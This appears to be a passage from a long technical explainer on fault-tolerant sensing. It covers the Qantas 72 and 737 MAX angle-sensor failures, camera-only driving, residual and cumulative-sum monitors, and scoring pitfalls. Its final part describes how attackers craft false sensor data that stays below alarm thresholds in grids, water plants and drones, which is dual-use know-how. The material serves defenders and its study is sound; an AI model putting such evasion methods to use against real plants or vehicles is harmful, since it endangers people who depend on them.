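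Two of the aircraft's three angle sensors sat close together on the right side of the fuselage, and the third was on the left. If the aircraft slipped sideways, both sensors on the right could be wrong by a similar amount, and the median of the three would then be wrong too. The ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of Australia's transport safety investigator, explains that the flight-control computers therefore averaged sensors 1 and 2, one from each side. If either strayed too far from the median of all three, the computers kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds. They rejected a unit for the rest of the flight only if it stayed wrong for more than a second.

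The faulty unit sent short bursts of false data, and the first dive unfolded in four steps:

1. A false spike from sensor 1's unit triggered the 1.2-second hold, but ended too soon for the computers to reject the unit.
2. A second spike was under way when the hold ended. At that moment, the computers used the new average without checking it.
3. They averaged the false 50.6 degrees with the correct 2.3 degrees from sensor 2, and took the angle of attack to be about 26 degrees.
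4. Two protections responded to this apparent stall by pushing the nose down. For almost two seconds, the captain's control stick had no effect.

The backup computers did not help. Each computer had two channels that checked each other. Different teams wrote the software for the two channels, but both teams worked from the same specification. After the first dive, a second computer took over the elevators, the tail surfaces that pitch the aircraft up or down. It used the same rule, and the aircraft dived again less than three minutes later.

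The ATSB calls the rule very effective in general, and this was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours. Airbus has since redesigned the rule so that false data from any one unit cannot affect it, according to a separate ATSB notice (2011). Designers still need to test a filter's timing as much as its thresholds, including with errors that come in bursts. Having several teams write the software doesn't protect against a mistake in the specification they share.

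Airbus also knew that if two sensors went wrong together by a similar amount, the computers would reject the correct one. It judged a simultaneous failure "extremely improbable", a category for events rarer than one in a billion flight hours. Seven weeks after the Qantas accident, two sensors on the XL Airways A320 froze at almost the same angle.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX 8 has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side (Fear of Landing, *The faulty AOA sensor on Ethiopian flight 302*, citing US investigators' comments). But MCAS, a control function that pushed the nose down when the angle of attack seemed too high, used only one of them on any flight and did not compare the two. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

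Indonesia's investigators found that the Lion Air sensor read about 21 degrees too high, probably because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. In the Ethiopian case, the BEA thought a bird strike was the most likely cause of the sensor's failure, according to AIN's *French BEA Concurs with NTSB on Gaps in ET Max Crash Report* (2023), while Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault. The BEA also criticised the crew for carrying out only part of the stall procedure. In both crashes, the sensor on the other side of the aircraft was still working.

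These were single failures, and the lesson for designers is to count the sensors a control function reads rather than the sensors installed. Detecting a disagreement between the two sensors would have been enough here, because the aircraft can fly without MCAS. Boeing's revised MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if their readings differ by 5.5 degrees or more.

### What different kinds of sensor share

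Diverse redundancy lowers $\beta$, because fewer causes affect two different kinds of sensor. Ice in a Pitot probe, for example, doesn't change the speed that a GNSS receiver calculates. But even after a large reduction, shared failures still account for most of the risk. If mixing sensor types cut $\beta$ from 5% to 0.5% in the earlier example, the shared term would fall to 5 in 10 million, still about 17 times the independent term.

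Weather can make two sensors fail together even when it doesn't always disable both. Suppose the shuttle drives in dense fog during 2% of its hours, and its camera and lidar each fail in half of those hours but never in clear weather. Each then fails in 1% of all hours. If their failures within the fog are independent, both fail in a quarter of the foggy hours, which is 1 in every 200 hours overall. Multiplying the two 1% rates would wrongly give 1 in 10,000. A yearly average doesn't show this difference, so designers need separate failure rates for each kind of weather.

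Other shared causes lie inside the vehicle:

- Power is the simplest. A camera, a lidar and a radar on one supply all stop when it fails.
- Clocks matter because the software has to match readings taken at the same moment. If a shared clock stamps every reading 50 milliseconds late, a shuttle moving at 15 m/s places everything 0.75 m from where it should be, and all its sensors agree.
- Calibration and mounting can shift several sensors together. If a knock turns the roof rack by one degree, every sensor on it places an object 50 m ahead almost 0.9 m to one side.
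- Software that combines the readings can mishandle good data from all of them, and no extra sensor fixes that.
- Training data can leave the same gap in separate models. If engineers train a camera model and a lidar model on the same drives, and none of those drives includes an overturned lorry, both models may miss one.

Aircraft designers protect against some of these causes by separating equipment. According to the ATSB, Airbus put the A330's flight computers in different places, kept their electrical routes apart and used different hardware for the primary and secondary computers. Airbus also left the clocks unsynchronised so that the computers would sample the sensors at slightly different times. A driverless car has less room to separate equipment, and it usually needs synchronised clocks to combine images with lidar data.

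### The dispute over camera-only driving

Waymo and Tesla disagree about whether a driverless car needs different kinds of sensor. When Waymo announced its sixth-generation robotaxi system in August 2024, it listed 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, with overlapping views up to 500 metres away, by day and night and in a range of weather. Waymo argues that one kind of sensor can cover for another's weaknesses.

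Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and relies on cameras to detect other road users. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that year that when radar and vision disagree, vision is the one to believe because it is much more precise. In August 2025, he wrote on X that lidar and radar reduce safety because of "sensor contention", and that Tesla had turned off its radars to make its cars safer. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, explained in a 2021 talk that a radar that is poor at judging height can mistake a bridge for a stationary vehicle, and a car that relies on it may brake for no reason.

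Tesla has a point about badly combined sensors. Qantas 72 shows that a rule for combining readings can let a single bad source through, and the Pony.ai crash in Fremont shows that a false conflict can be dangerous. But although removing the radar ends the disagreement, it leaves no radar reading to check the camera against when the camera is wrong. Musk's question is the two-sensor problem again, and a car can often slow down while the conflict lasts. This works only if conflicts are rare, because frequent unnecessary braking is also risky.

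Low sun or darkness can affect several cameras at once, and the same trained software interprets all their images, so adding cameras doesn't replace a different kind of sensor. In October 2024, the US road-safety regulator NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. Opening an investigation doesn't establish that the system was defective, or that lidar or radar would have prevented the crashes. Waymo's cars have extra sensors, but their software can still misinterpret objects, as the company's recall over collisions with gates and chains shows.

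Musk also claimed in the same 2025 post that Waymo's cars couldn't drive on highways because of sensor conflicts. Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public three months later.

### Why crash rates don't settle it

Differences between Waymo's and Tesla's crash rates can't be attributed to their sensors alone, because their fleets differ in many other ways. They drive on different roads, in different weather and at different speeds, and use different software and maps. Waymo publishes figures for cars with nobody at the wheel, while Tesla's come largely from cars whose drivers must supervise the system and can step in before a crash. The companies also count crashes differently.

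The mix of roads alone can reverse a comparison. Suppose fleet A drives only on city streets and has 4 crashes per million miles. Fleet B has 6 crashes per million miles on city streets and 1 on freeways, where it does 80% of its driving. Its overall rate is

$$0.2 \times 6 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$$

crashes per million miles. Fleet B looks twice as safe, although it crashes 50% more often on the only kind of road that both fleets use.

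Adjusting for the type of road would fix this example, but it wouldn't separate the effect of the sensors from that of the software. Even Tesla's removal of radar doesn't isolate the sensors, because the company changed its vision software at the same time. A fairer test would keep the vehicles, routes, weather and driving rules the same and change only the sensors. Engineers would have to train a camera-only version of the software separately, with as much effort as the lidar version received, because software trained to rely on lidar may do badly when the lidar is switched off.

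## How does a monitor detect a false reading while the machine is running?

A runtime monitor checks whether each new reading is plausible at that moment. The simplest monitors compare the reading with fixed limits. More sensitive ones predict the reading and track the difference between the predicted and actual values.

### Checks that need no prediction

A range check rejects values that the machine cannot reach. If the shuttle never exceeds 15 m/s, a wheel encoder that reports 40 m/s is wrong. A rate-of-change check rejects impossible jumps, such as a GNSS position that moves 3 m sideways in a tenth of a second. The A330's rule against a 30-knot fall in airspeed within one second was a rate-of-change check.

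A timing check uses each reading's timestamp and sequence number to detect missing readings and reject any that are repeated or too old. The monitor can also look for readings that never change. GNSS positions scatter slightly even when the shuttle stands still, so ten identical positions in a row suggest a frozen receiver.

These checks need very little computation, and an engineer can easily see why one raised an alarm, but they miss a lot. *Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones* (2025) tested a monitor that combines rules extracted from flight data with models that learn what normal flight looks like. The rules alone caught only 28% of the actuator faults and had a false-positive rate of 2.33%. The learned models alone had a lower false-positive rate, 0.58%, but detected very little in one of the wind tests and one of the sensor-fault tests. Together, the rules and models detected an average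 of 93.84% of anomalies.

A GNSS position that drifts from the true position by 10 cm per second would pass all the fixed checks, although it would be 3 m wrong after half a minute. To catch the drift sooner, the monitor has to predict what the position should be.

### Prediction, residual and correction

The Kalman filter repeats three steps for every reading. For the shuttle's position along its lane, they are:

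1. **Prediction.** The filter adds the distance travelled since the last update, $\hat{x}^- = \hat{x} + v\,\Delta t$. Its uncertainty grows from $P$ to $P^- = P + Q$, where $Q$ allows for imperfections in the model.
2. **Residual.** It subtracts the prediction from the reading, $r = y - \hat{x}^-$.
3. **Correction.** It moves the estimate part of the way towards the reading, $\hat{x} = \hat{x}^- + K r$, with
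$$K = \frac{P^-}{P^- + R}.$$

$P^-$ and $R$ are the variances (squared standard deviations) of the prediction and the sensor, so $K$ is large when the sensor is more accurate than the prediction. After the correction, the variance of the estimate falls to $(1-K)P^-$.

Suppose the standard deviation is 0.22 m for the prediction and 0.45 m for GNSS. The variances are about 0.05 and 0.2, so $K = 0.2$. The residual combines both errors, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25} = 0.5$ m. If the model is right, the residuals average zero and are independent of each other, so a persistent pattern in them means either the sensor or the model is wrong.

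The correction step can hide a false reading from the monitor. If the GNSS position jumps by 3 m, the first residual is 3 m, but the filter then moves its estimate by 0.6 m and the next residual is only 2.4 m. After ten updates the residual is about 0.3 m, because the estimate has moved most of the way to the false position. A monitor that uses this residual has about a second to detect the jump.

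The monitor can leave out any reading whose residual is too large. It can also compare GNSS with a prediction based only on the wheels and lidar matching, so that a constant GNSS error remains detectable. The calculations below assume the second method.

Some drones already have a residual monitor. *Sensor Deprivation Attacks for Stealthy UAV Manipulation* (2024) describes the one in ArduPilot, a widely used open-source autopilot. This monitor makes the drone land when the residuals of its Kalman filter exceed a limit.

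### How high to set the limit

If the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, a limit of 1.5 m (three standard deviations) produces about 97 false alarms an hour. Only 0.27% of normal residuals exceed the limit, but the shuttle takes ten readings a second, or 36,000 an hour. To reduce false alarms to one per 1,000 hours, the engineer has to raise the limit to about 2.8 m.

When a sensor reports several quantities, the monitor can test them together with the chi-squared statistic

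$$z = r^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,r.$$

Here $r$ is the list of residuals, and $\Sigma$ describes how much each residual normally varies and how much they vary together. If the residuals are uncorrelated, $z$ is the sum of each squared residual divided by that residual's variance.

*Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) shows how to choose the threshold from the false-alarm rate $A$, which is one divided by the average number of readings between false alarms. With two residuals, the probability that the detector's statistic $z$ exceeds a threshold $\alpha$ is $e^{-\alpha/2}$, so $\alpha = -2\ln A$. A false-alarm rate of 0.27% gives a threshold of 11.8, and one false alarm per 1,000 hours, at ten readings per second, gives 34.8.

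Suppose a GNSS reading is off by 1.3 m along the lane, where the standard deviation is 0.5 m, and by 0.5 m sideways, where it is 0.2 m. These errors are 2.6 and 2.5 standard deviations, so neither exceeds a three-sigma limit. But together they give $z = 2.6^2 + 2.5^2 \approx 13$, which exceeds the combined test's limit of 11.8. A windowed version of the test combines the last several readings, which makes it more sensitive to persistent errors.

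### Adding up small residuals

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, has no fixed window. It keeps a running total $S$, which starts at zero, and updates it with every reading:

$$S \leftarrow \max(0,\; S + |r| - b).$$

The monitor raises an alarm when $S$ passes a limit. The constant $b$ must be larger than the average size of a normal residual, or $S$ would climb even when nothing is wrong. For the shuttle that average is 0.4 m, so $b = 0.5$ m makes $S$ fall by 0.1 m per reading on average, and the maximum in the formula keeps it from going below zero. If GNSS is off by a constant 1 m, the average residual rises to about 1 m and $S$ climbs by about 0.5 m per reading.

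There is no exact formula for the false-alarm rate of this test. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) derives approximate ones and checks them in a simulation of a chemical reactor. For the shuttle, a standard approximation gives one false alarm per 1,000 hours at a limit of about 8 m. (That is a limit on the accumulated total, so it doesn't mean the shuttle has to be 8 m off.)

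The table compares this with limits on single readings, and with a rule that requires three readings in a row to exceed 1.5 m.

| Test | False alarms | Average delay, 1 m error | Average delay, 3 m error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading over 1.5 m | 97 an hour | 0.6 s | 0.1 s |
| One reading over 2.8 m | 1 per 1,000 hours | 10 minutes | 0.2 s |
| Three in a row over 1.5 m | 1 per 1,400 hours | 30 s | 0.3 s |
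| Cumulative sum over 4 m | 1 every half hour | 0.8 s | 0.2 s |
| Cumulative sum over 8 m | 1 per 1,000 hours | 1.6 s | 0.4 s |

At the same false-alarm rate, the cumulative sum detects a 1 m error hundreds of times faster than the single-reading test but a 3 m error slightly more slowly, so it makes sense to run both. The sum also detects the drift of 10 cm per second after about nine seconds, roughly half the time the 2.8 m limit takes.

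Halving the limit on the sum halves the delay, but makes false alarms about 2,000 times more frequent. A constant error of 0.3 m doesn't make the sum climb, because the average residual stays below $b$. An attacker who knows $b$ and the limit can exploit this.

The advantage also depends on keeping the prediction separate from GNSS. If the prediction came from a filter that follows GNSS, the residual from a constant 1 m error would fade within a second and add only about 1 m to the sum.

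### Why most alarms can still be false

Suppose one trip in 10,000 is attacked, and a monitor catches 99% of attacks and falsely flags 1% of normal trips. Out of a million trips, 100 are attacked and the monitor flags 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 normal trips, so only 99 of its 10,098 alarms, or about 1%, are correct.

Catching the last missed attack would barely change this figure, but reducing false alarms would change it much more. With half-hour trips and one false alarm per 1,000 hours, the monitor flags about 0.05% of normal trips, and about one alarm in six is correct. Even then, a fleet of 1,000 shuttles driving ten hours a day would have ten false alarms a day. Someone has to investigate each one, or the shuttles need a response that is safe even when the alarm is false.

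The calculation also depends on where the machine operates. Aviation Week's *Spoofing* quotes Simon Innocent of the equipment maker Honeywell, who said that almost all long-haul flights from Europe towards Asia and the Middle East encounter GPS interference. If half of all trips were attacked, 99% of the same monitor's alarms would be right. (Honeywell sells protection against interference, so its figures need independent confirmation.)

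### Satellite integrity monitoring

Aircraft have a residual test inside many of their GPS receivers, called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). As Xu and colleagues explain, a receiver calculates its position from its pseudorange to each satellite and from the satellite's own position, which the signal contains. A pseudorange is the distance implied by the signal's travel time, including an unknown error from the receiver's clock:

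$$\rho_i = \lVert s_i - p \rVert + c\,\delta.$$

Here $s_i$ is the position of satellite $i$, $p$ is the receiver's position, $\delta$ is its clock error and $c$ is the speed of light. There are four unknowns (three coordinates and the clock error), so the receiver needs four satellites. With only four, a wrong pseudorange usually still gives a position, so the receiver doesn't detect the error. With a fifth, it can detect the error because no position fits all five measurements. With a sixth, it can leave out each satellite in turn and find the one whose removal makes the rest agree.

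Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) tests whether a satellite navigation receiver's pseudoranges agree with each other, which works well when one satellite is faulty. But if an attacker forges the signals so that every pseudorange has the value it would have 300 m further east, the receiver computes a position 300 m too far east. The residuals are as small as on a normal day, so RAIM doesn't detect the error. More satellites don't help if the attacker forges their signals too.

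Aircraft Performance Group, a flight-software company quoted in Aviation Week, makes the same point more cautiously, saying that sophisticated spoofing can "sometimes evade basic RAIM detection". Less careful spoofing may still produce signals that conflict, especially if the receiver picks up both real and false ones. To detect false signals that agree with each other, the monitor needs a source of data outside the satellite system, such as the inertial prediction described above.

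### Monitors built on a vehicle's physics

Researchers have extended the residual test from single sensors to the behaviour of whole vehicles. Akowuah and Kong define a physical invariant as a property that a system always has because its state follows the laws of physics. For example, a drone that tilts to the left must accelerate to the left. If its sensors report the tilt without the acceleration, something is wrong with the sensors, the motors or the model.

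Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles*, built an early monitor for drones and small ground rovers. For each type of vehicle, they fitted the coefficients of a set of linear equations to data from normal missions. About five missions were enough. The monitor ran the equations alongside the controller and added up the squared differences between the predicted and reported motion. It raised an alarm if the average over a time window passed a limit, and reset the total when the window ended. The windows ranged from 0.5 to 4.7 seconds, depending on the vehicle.

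Researchers tested the monitor on 11 set-ups, four with real vehicles and the rest in simulation. It raised no alarms in 20 normal missions per set-up. In another 20 missions per set-up, it detected every attack, after 0.2 seconds on average. Code inside the vehicle carried out these attacks by altering sensor values, motor commands or control settings, because the researchers lacked equipment for physical attacks, such as sound emitters.

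Zero false alarms in 220 missions does not rule out a false alarm rate of 1% per mission. A monitor with that rate would have an 11% chance of raising no false alarms in a test this size, and only about 1% of its alarms would be right in the earlier example. Some of the attacks were also very large. In the test of different attack sizes, the setting labelled 10% replaced the drone's roll angle with random values of up to 36 degrees either way.

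*SAVIOR* (Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues, 2020) replaced the design's linear equations with the nonlinear equations of flight, and its time window with a cumulative sum for each sensor. It made predictions with an extended Kalman filter, a version of the Kalman filter for nonlinear models. On a drone, SAVIOR detected almost all of the attacks with a false-alarm rate below 2%. The team's own implementation of Choi and colleagues' method had a false-alarm rate of about 40% at the same level of detection.

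The result depends heavily on the test, as the gap between 40% and the original zero shows. Choi and colleagues chose the window and limit separately for each vehicle, while Quinonez and colleagues used a three-second window for the comparison and tested different attacks. Still, their explanation for the gap is convincing. A poor prediction forces the designer to raise the limit, and a weak attack can go unnoticed if the total resets before reaching it.

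SAVIOR used only about 5% of the drone's processor time and 2% of the small car's. It flagged a false GPS position on the drone after 0.2 seconds and a half-metre shift in the car's view of its lane after 0.1 seconds. Here too, software injected the false data, so the results show how the monitor handles a false reading but not whether an attacker could produce one with a transmitter or a loudspeaker.

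### Water plants and the problem of scoring

SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, is a standard test bed for such monitors in industrial plants. It purifies five gallons of water a minute in six stages, according to *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026). *PhaseNet++* (2026) reports that the plant's operators recorded seven days of normal running, followed by four days in which they launched 36 attacks. Researchers train a monitor on the first seven days and then test whether it detects the attacks.

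*SRLR* (2025) reports that about 12% of the readings in the test data are under attack. This is far more than operators would expect in a real plant, and it makes monitors look better than they would there. On this data, 93% of the alarms from the detector in the base-rate example (99% detection, 1% false alarms) would be correct.

Researchers usually report a monitor's performance as an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) with recall (the share of attacked readings that the monitor finds). The monitor in *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) scored 0.832 on SWaT with a recall of 0.766, which implies a precision of about 91%. Since 12% of the readings were under attack, the monitor raised false alarms on about 1% of the normal readings. If only one reading in 10,000 were under attack, a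 monitor with the same recall and false-alarm rate would be right in fewer than 1% of its alarms.

The same monitor scored only 0.615 on WADI, a water-distribution test bed with 127 sensor and actuator channels. The paper attributes the low score partly to three of the 15 attacks, which changed the readings by less than one standard deviation of the normal noise.

A common scoring method called point adjustment inflates results further. If the monitor flags a single reading during an attack, the method counts every reading in that attack as detected. An average attack in SWaT lasts about 1,500 readings, so a fake monitor that ignores the sensors and flags 1% of readings at random would almost certainly flag at least one of them. If all the attacks were that long, the fake monitor's F1 score would be about 0.96 with point adjustment and 0.02 without it.

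The adjustment doesn't always raise scores this much. *SRLR* reports scores with and without it for a simulated power-grid controller, where a weak detector's score rose only from 0.336 to 0.354. But an adjusted score alone doesn't show whether a monitor is any good. PhaseNet++ omits the adjustment and sets its limit from normal data only, at a level that 1% of normal windows exceed.

Some kind of adjustment seems reasonable, because an operator needs one alarm per attack, not a flag on all 1,500 readings. A fairer score would count the attacks caught soon enough to be useful and the false alarms per day. The choice of score can change which monitor appears best. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) cites earlier work in which rankings shifted substantially with the metric, the tuning and the test procedure.

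### When conditions change

All these monitors rely on future normal readings resembling the ones used to set the limits. Bulusu points out that real noise rarely follows a bell curve, that parts wear, and that conditions change with the seasons.

Even rare noisy readings can greatly increase false alarms. Suppose one GNSS reading in 10,000 comes from a spot near tall buildings, where residuals have a standard deviation of 2 m instead of 0.5 m. About 16% of those residuals exceed the 2.8 m limit, so the shuttle has a false alarm about every 1.75 hours instead of every 1,000 hours. Errors near buildings also tend to last for several seconds, and a 1 m error that lasts two seconds is enough to trigger the cumulative-sum test.

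Wind can also cause false alarms on drones. SAVIOR raised them when Quinonez and colleagues simulated a sudden gust, because the controller was compensating for a force that the model didn't include. Adding wind measurements to the model eliminated the false alarms in simulation, but the team couldn't check this on the real drone because there was no significant wind during its flights. Choi and colleagues reported small errors in winds of up to 25 m/s and a sharp increase at 30 m/s, but acknowledged that conditions outside the training missions could cause false alarms.

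Moving a monitor to a different machine can also cause false alarms. *Predictable by Design, Vulnerable by Nature* (2024) ran SAVIOR's published code in a simulated drone, and the code raised alarms during a normal take-off. It had been tuned for an Intel drone that is no longer sold, so the result is weak evidence about the method itself, but it does show that an operator has to refit such a monitor before using it on a different machine.

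A monitor can keep updating its model of normal behaviour. *Adaptive Gaussian Mixture Models-based Anomaly Detection for under-constrained Cable-Driven Parallel Robots* (2025) tested this on robots that move a platform with cables, using wind as the disturbance. Without updates, two versions of the monitor accepted only about half of the normal samples, because the robot's behaviour had drifted. With updates, the average acceptance rate was 95.4%. However, a monitor that adapts to slow wear may also adapt to a slow attack and miss it.

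The most direct recent test is Blakely's *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026). Blakely compared 11 detectors on disturbances designed as an attacker might design them, applied to a simulated chemical process and to data from a real sodium test facility. Each detector had to keep its false-positive rate to 0.1%, which would still mean 36 false alarms an hour on the shuttle.

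In simulation, at the second of four severity levels, the classical statistical methods detected 100% of six of the seven disturbances, while the neural networks reached 89% or better on two. On the real plant's data, detection rates fell by amounts that varied with the detector and the disturbance, and the neural networks did worst. The simulated and real processes share no equipment, so some of the drop may come from the change of process rather than the move to real data. A buyer faces the same uncertainty, because a published score nearly always comes from a different plant.

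The safest way to set a limit is therefore to record the machine's own residuals in normal service. To be 95% confident that false alarms occur no more than once per 1,000 hours, an operator needs about 3,000 hours of service without a false alarm. The fleet of 1,000 shuttles would collect those hours in about three hours, but recording residuals in every season would take a year.

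## Can an attacker stay below the alarm threshold?

An attacker who knows how a monitor works can often craft false readings that never set it off, which researchers call a stealthy attack. Some stealthy attacks leave the residual unchanged, and others keep it small enough to pass for noise. Lowering the alarm threshold helps only against the second kind.

### False readings that leave no residual

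The best-known result comes from electricity grids. A control room cannot observe the state of a whole grid directly, so it estimates the state from hundreds of meters. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) showed that an attacker can shift this estimate without changing the residual.

They write the readings as $z = Hx + e$, where $x$ is the state, $e$ is the noise, and the matrix $H$ gives the reading each meter should have in any state. The control room calculates the state that fits the readings best,

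$$\hat{x} = (H^{T}WH)^{-1}H^{T}W\,z,$$

where $W$ gives more weight to more accurate meters. It raises an alarm if the residual, $z - H\hat{x}$, is too large overall.

Now the attacker chooses an error $c$ and adds $a = Hc$ to the readings. The estimate becomes

$$(H^{T}WH)^{-1}H^{T}W\,(z + Hc) = \hat{x} + c,$$

because the matrices in front of $Hc$ cancel $H$ and leave only $c$. The new residual is

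$$z + Hc - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x}.$$

The false readings are the ones that working meters would give if the state were different by $c$. The estimate is therefore wrong by $c$, but the residual doesn't change. This holds for any $c$, so lowering the threshold doesn't help.

For example, three sensors track two shuttles on the same road. One measures shuttle A's position (100 m), another measures shuttle B's (150 m), and the third measures the gap between them (50 m). If the attacker changes only A's position reading to 103 m, the three readings conflict. If the attacker also changes the gap reading to 47 m, they agree again, and A's estimated position is 3 m too far forward. The readings also agree if the attacker adds 3 m to both position readings and leaves the gap reading unchanged.

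The attacker therefore has to know $H$ and be able to alter the right sensors. With $m$ sensors and $n$ unknown quantities, Liu and colleagues prove that any $m-n+1$ sensors are enough for a hidden attack. For the shuttles, that is two out of three. In a large system, fewer can be enough. In their simulations of a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, an attacker who controlled a random 40% of the meters could almost always find a hidden attack, while one who could choose the meters needed only four. Setting one particular quantity to a chosen false value usually took ten meters.

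The team acknowledges that these requirements are hard to meet, because power companies normally keep grid configurations confidential and protect their meters. The simulations also used a simplified linear model of the grid. But the result does show that a large error need not leave a large residual, contrary to a common assumption.

Protecting some of the sensors can block the attack. If the attacker cannot alter a sensor, its entry in $Hc$ must be zero. If the protected sensors determine the whole state, the only $c$ that makes all their entries zero is $c = 0$, which is no attack. For the shuttles, protecting the sensors for B's position and the gap is enough, because those two readings also determine A's position. If only the gap sensor is protected, the attacker can still shift both position readings by the same amount.

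This takes at least one protected sensor for each unknown quantity, or about 300 of the 1,122 meters in the test grid. An operator who can't protect that many can at least find the weakest points. Lee and colleagues use a measure called the security index, the smallest number of sensors an attacker must control to remain undetectable. It is two for the shuttles and at most four for the test grid.

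Below that number, an attacker can hide only errors small enough to pass as noise. Suppose three sensors measure the shuttle's sideways position, each accurate to within $v$, and the monitor raises an alarm if any of them differs from their average by more than $\sqrt{3}\,v$. If one sensor is correct and there is no alarm, that sensor is within $v$ of the truth and the average is within $\sqrt{3}\,v$ of that sensor. Lee and colleagues' formula therefore limits the hidden error to $(\sqrt{3}+1)\,v$, or about $2.7v$. This is 55 cm for sensors accurate to 20 cm, which keeps the shuttle within its 75 cm margin. The limit rises to 82 cm if the sensors are accurate only to 30 cm, so the shuttle is no longer guaranteed to stay within the margin.

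### A slow drift

That limit applies to a single set of readings. But a filter carries its estimate forward to the next set, so small errors can add up.

Suppose the shuttle's filter predicts the vehicle's position along the lane from the wheels, then corrects the prediction by 0.1 of each GNSS residual. An attacker forges the GNSS position so that it is always 0.4 m ahead of the prediction. Each correction moves the estimate forward by 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 m, so at ten readings a second the estimate drifts by 0.4 m per second.

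The previous section's cumulative-sum test, which subtracts 0.5 m at every reading, gives

$$S \leftarrow \max(0,\; 0 + 0.4 - 0.5) = 0$$

every time. After half a minute the estimate is 12 m ahead of the shuttle, which would stop 12 m short of its platform, and the total is still zero.

This simplified calculation assumes that GNSS is the filter's only correction, the correction factor never changes, and the attacker knows the filter's prediction exactly. An attacker who could only add an offset to genuine, noisy GNSS positions would do slightly worse. With normal noise of 0.5 m, an offset of 0.4 m raises the average size of the residual to 0.52 m, so the total starts to climb. An offset of 0.3 m keeps the average below 0.5 m, but the estimate still drifts by about 0.3 m per second.

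The monitor could also use the sign of the residuals, which this test ignores. Genuine residuals are positive about as often as they are negative, while the forged ones are always positive. The average of 100 genuine residuals would rarely be more than 0.15 m from zero, so an average of 0.4 m is an obvious warning. But an attacker who knows about this second test can respond by making the forged readings drift more slowly.

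An independent position check is harder to get around. Suppose the monitor compares the GNSS position with one from lidar matching instead of the filter's own prediction. The difference starts at 0.4 m and grows by 0.04 m with every reading, because lidar matching doesn't follow the false estimate. Ignoring noise, the same cumulative sum passes its 8 m limit after 2.4 seconds, when the estimate is off by a little under 1 m. Slowing the drift delays the alarm, but the difference keeps growing as long as the attack continues.

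However, the check has to be truly independent. Lidar matching programs often start their search at the vehicle's current estimated position. If that position is false and the road's surroundings are repetitive, such as a tunnel or a row of identical posts, the program may find a false match nearby.

### Measuring the worst hidden damage

An attack that never triggers an alarm has a detection rate of zero, whatever the threshold, so Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) proposed a different measure in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*. They assume that the attacker knows the model, the test and the threshold, and adapts to any change in them. For each threshold, they calculate how far this attacker can push a chosen quantity per unit of time without triggering an alarm, and compare the result with the average time between false alarms.

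The shuttle's two tests from the previous section, a 2.8 m limit on single readings and a cumulative sum with an 8 m limit, each give one false alarm per 1,000 hours. An attacker can avoid triggering the single-reading test by holding every residual at 2.8 m, which makes the estimate drift by 2.8 m per second and leaves it 84 m wrong after half a minute. If the shuttle uses the cumulative sum, the attacker can hold the residual at 0.5 m and also let the sum rise to its 8 m limit once, which moves the estimate by a further 0.8 m. The error after half a minute is then about 16 m, more than 80% smaller than with the single-reading test at the same false alarm rate.

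Urbina and colleagues found the same pattern in a room-sized water-treatment plant. The attacker tried to make a tank overflow by reporting a water level that rose more slowly than the real one. The plant closes the inlet when the reported level reaches 0.8 m, and the tank overflows at 1.1 m, so the attacker had to hide more than 0.3 m of water before the inlet closed. The team ran 20 undetected attacks that lasted 40 minutes on average. When the alarm was based on single readings, every threshold that prevented a spill also caused many false alarms. An alarm based on the cumulative sum prevented a spill with about one false alarm every 170 minutes.

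That last figure is based on only eight hours of normal running and about three false alarms, so it is less reliable than the comparison between the two tests.

A better model of the process also reduces the damage. In another part of the plant, the attacker falsified the reading of a pH sensor to make the water more acidic, and a pH below 5 would damage the filters. A simple linear model let the attacker push the pH below 5 in less than three minutes. The best nonlinear model delayed this to more than five minutes, but the team found that no model could prevent it if the attacker had enough time.

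Limiting how long an attacker has therefore helps too. The tank attack had to succeed before the reported level reached 0.8 m. A trusted position fix, such as a roadside marker that the shuttle passes every ten seconds, could set a similar deadline for an attack on the shuttle. Even the best possible attack against the cumulative sum would then produce a hidden error of less than 6 m by the time the shuttle reached the next marker.

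Detection scores from ordinary tests don't show whether an attacker can stay below the alarm threshold. Before Urbina and colleagues tried adaptive attacks, their cumulative sum and simple linear model had caught every attack they launched on the pH control.

### Drones and rovers

Choi and colleagues' monitor for robotic vehicles detected every attack in its original tests, but none of those attacks was designed to evade detection. In *Out of Control*, Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman (2019) designed attacks to evade detection and tested them against this monitor and one based on an extended Kalman filter. They used a real drone, a real rover and simulations of both. As in the earlier tests, code on the vehicle carried out the attacks.

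The limits left attackers a lot of room. On the real drone, Choi and colleagues' monitor allowed the yaw error, the error in the direction the drone faces, to add up to 60 degrees over two seconds. False sensor data that stayed within this limit pushed the drone 11 m off course on a 50 m flight. The Kalman-filter monitor reduced this to 8 m, and running both monitors together was no better than running the stricter one alone. The rover ended up 9 m off course on a 36 m route with both monitors active. Each figure is an average of five missions.

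Dash and colleagues also simulated a drone with a tighter published limit of 5.6 degrees (for roll, over 1.8 seconds), and the deviation over 50 m fell to 4 m. But a limit that tight needs a model accurate enough to avoid constant false alarms.

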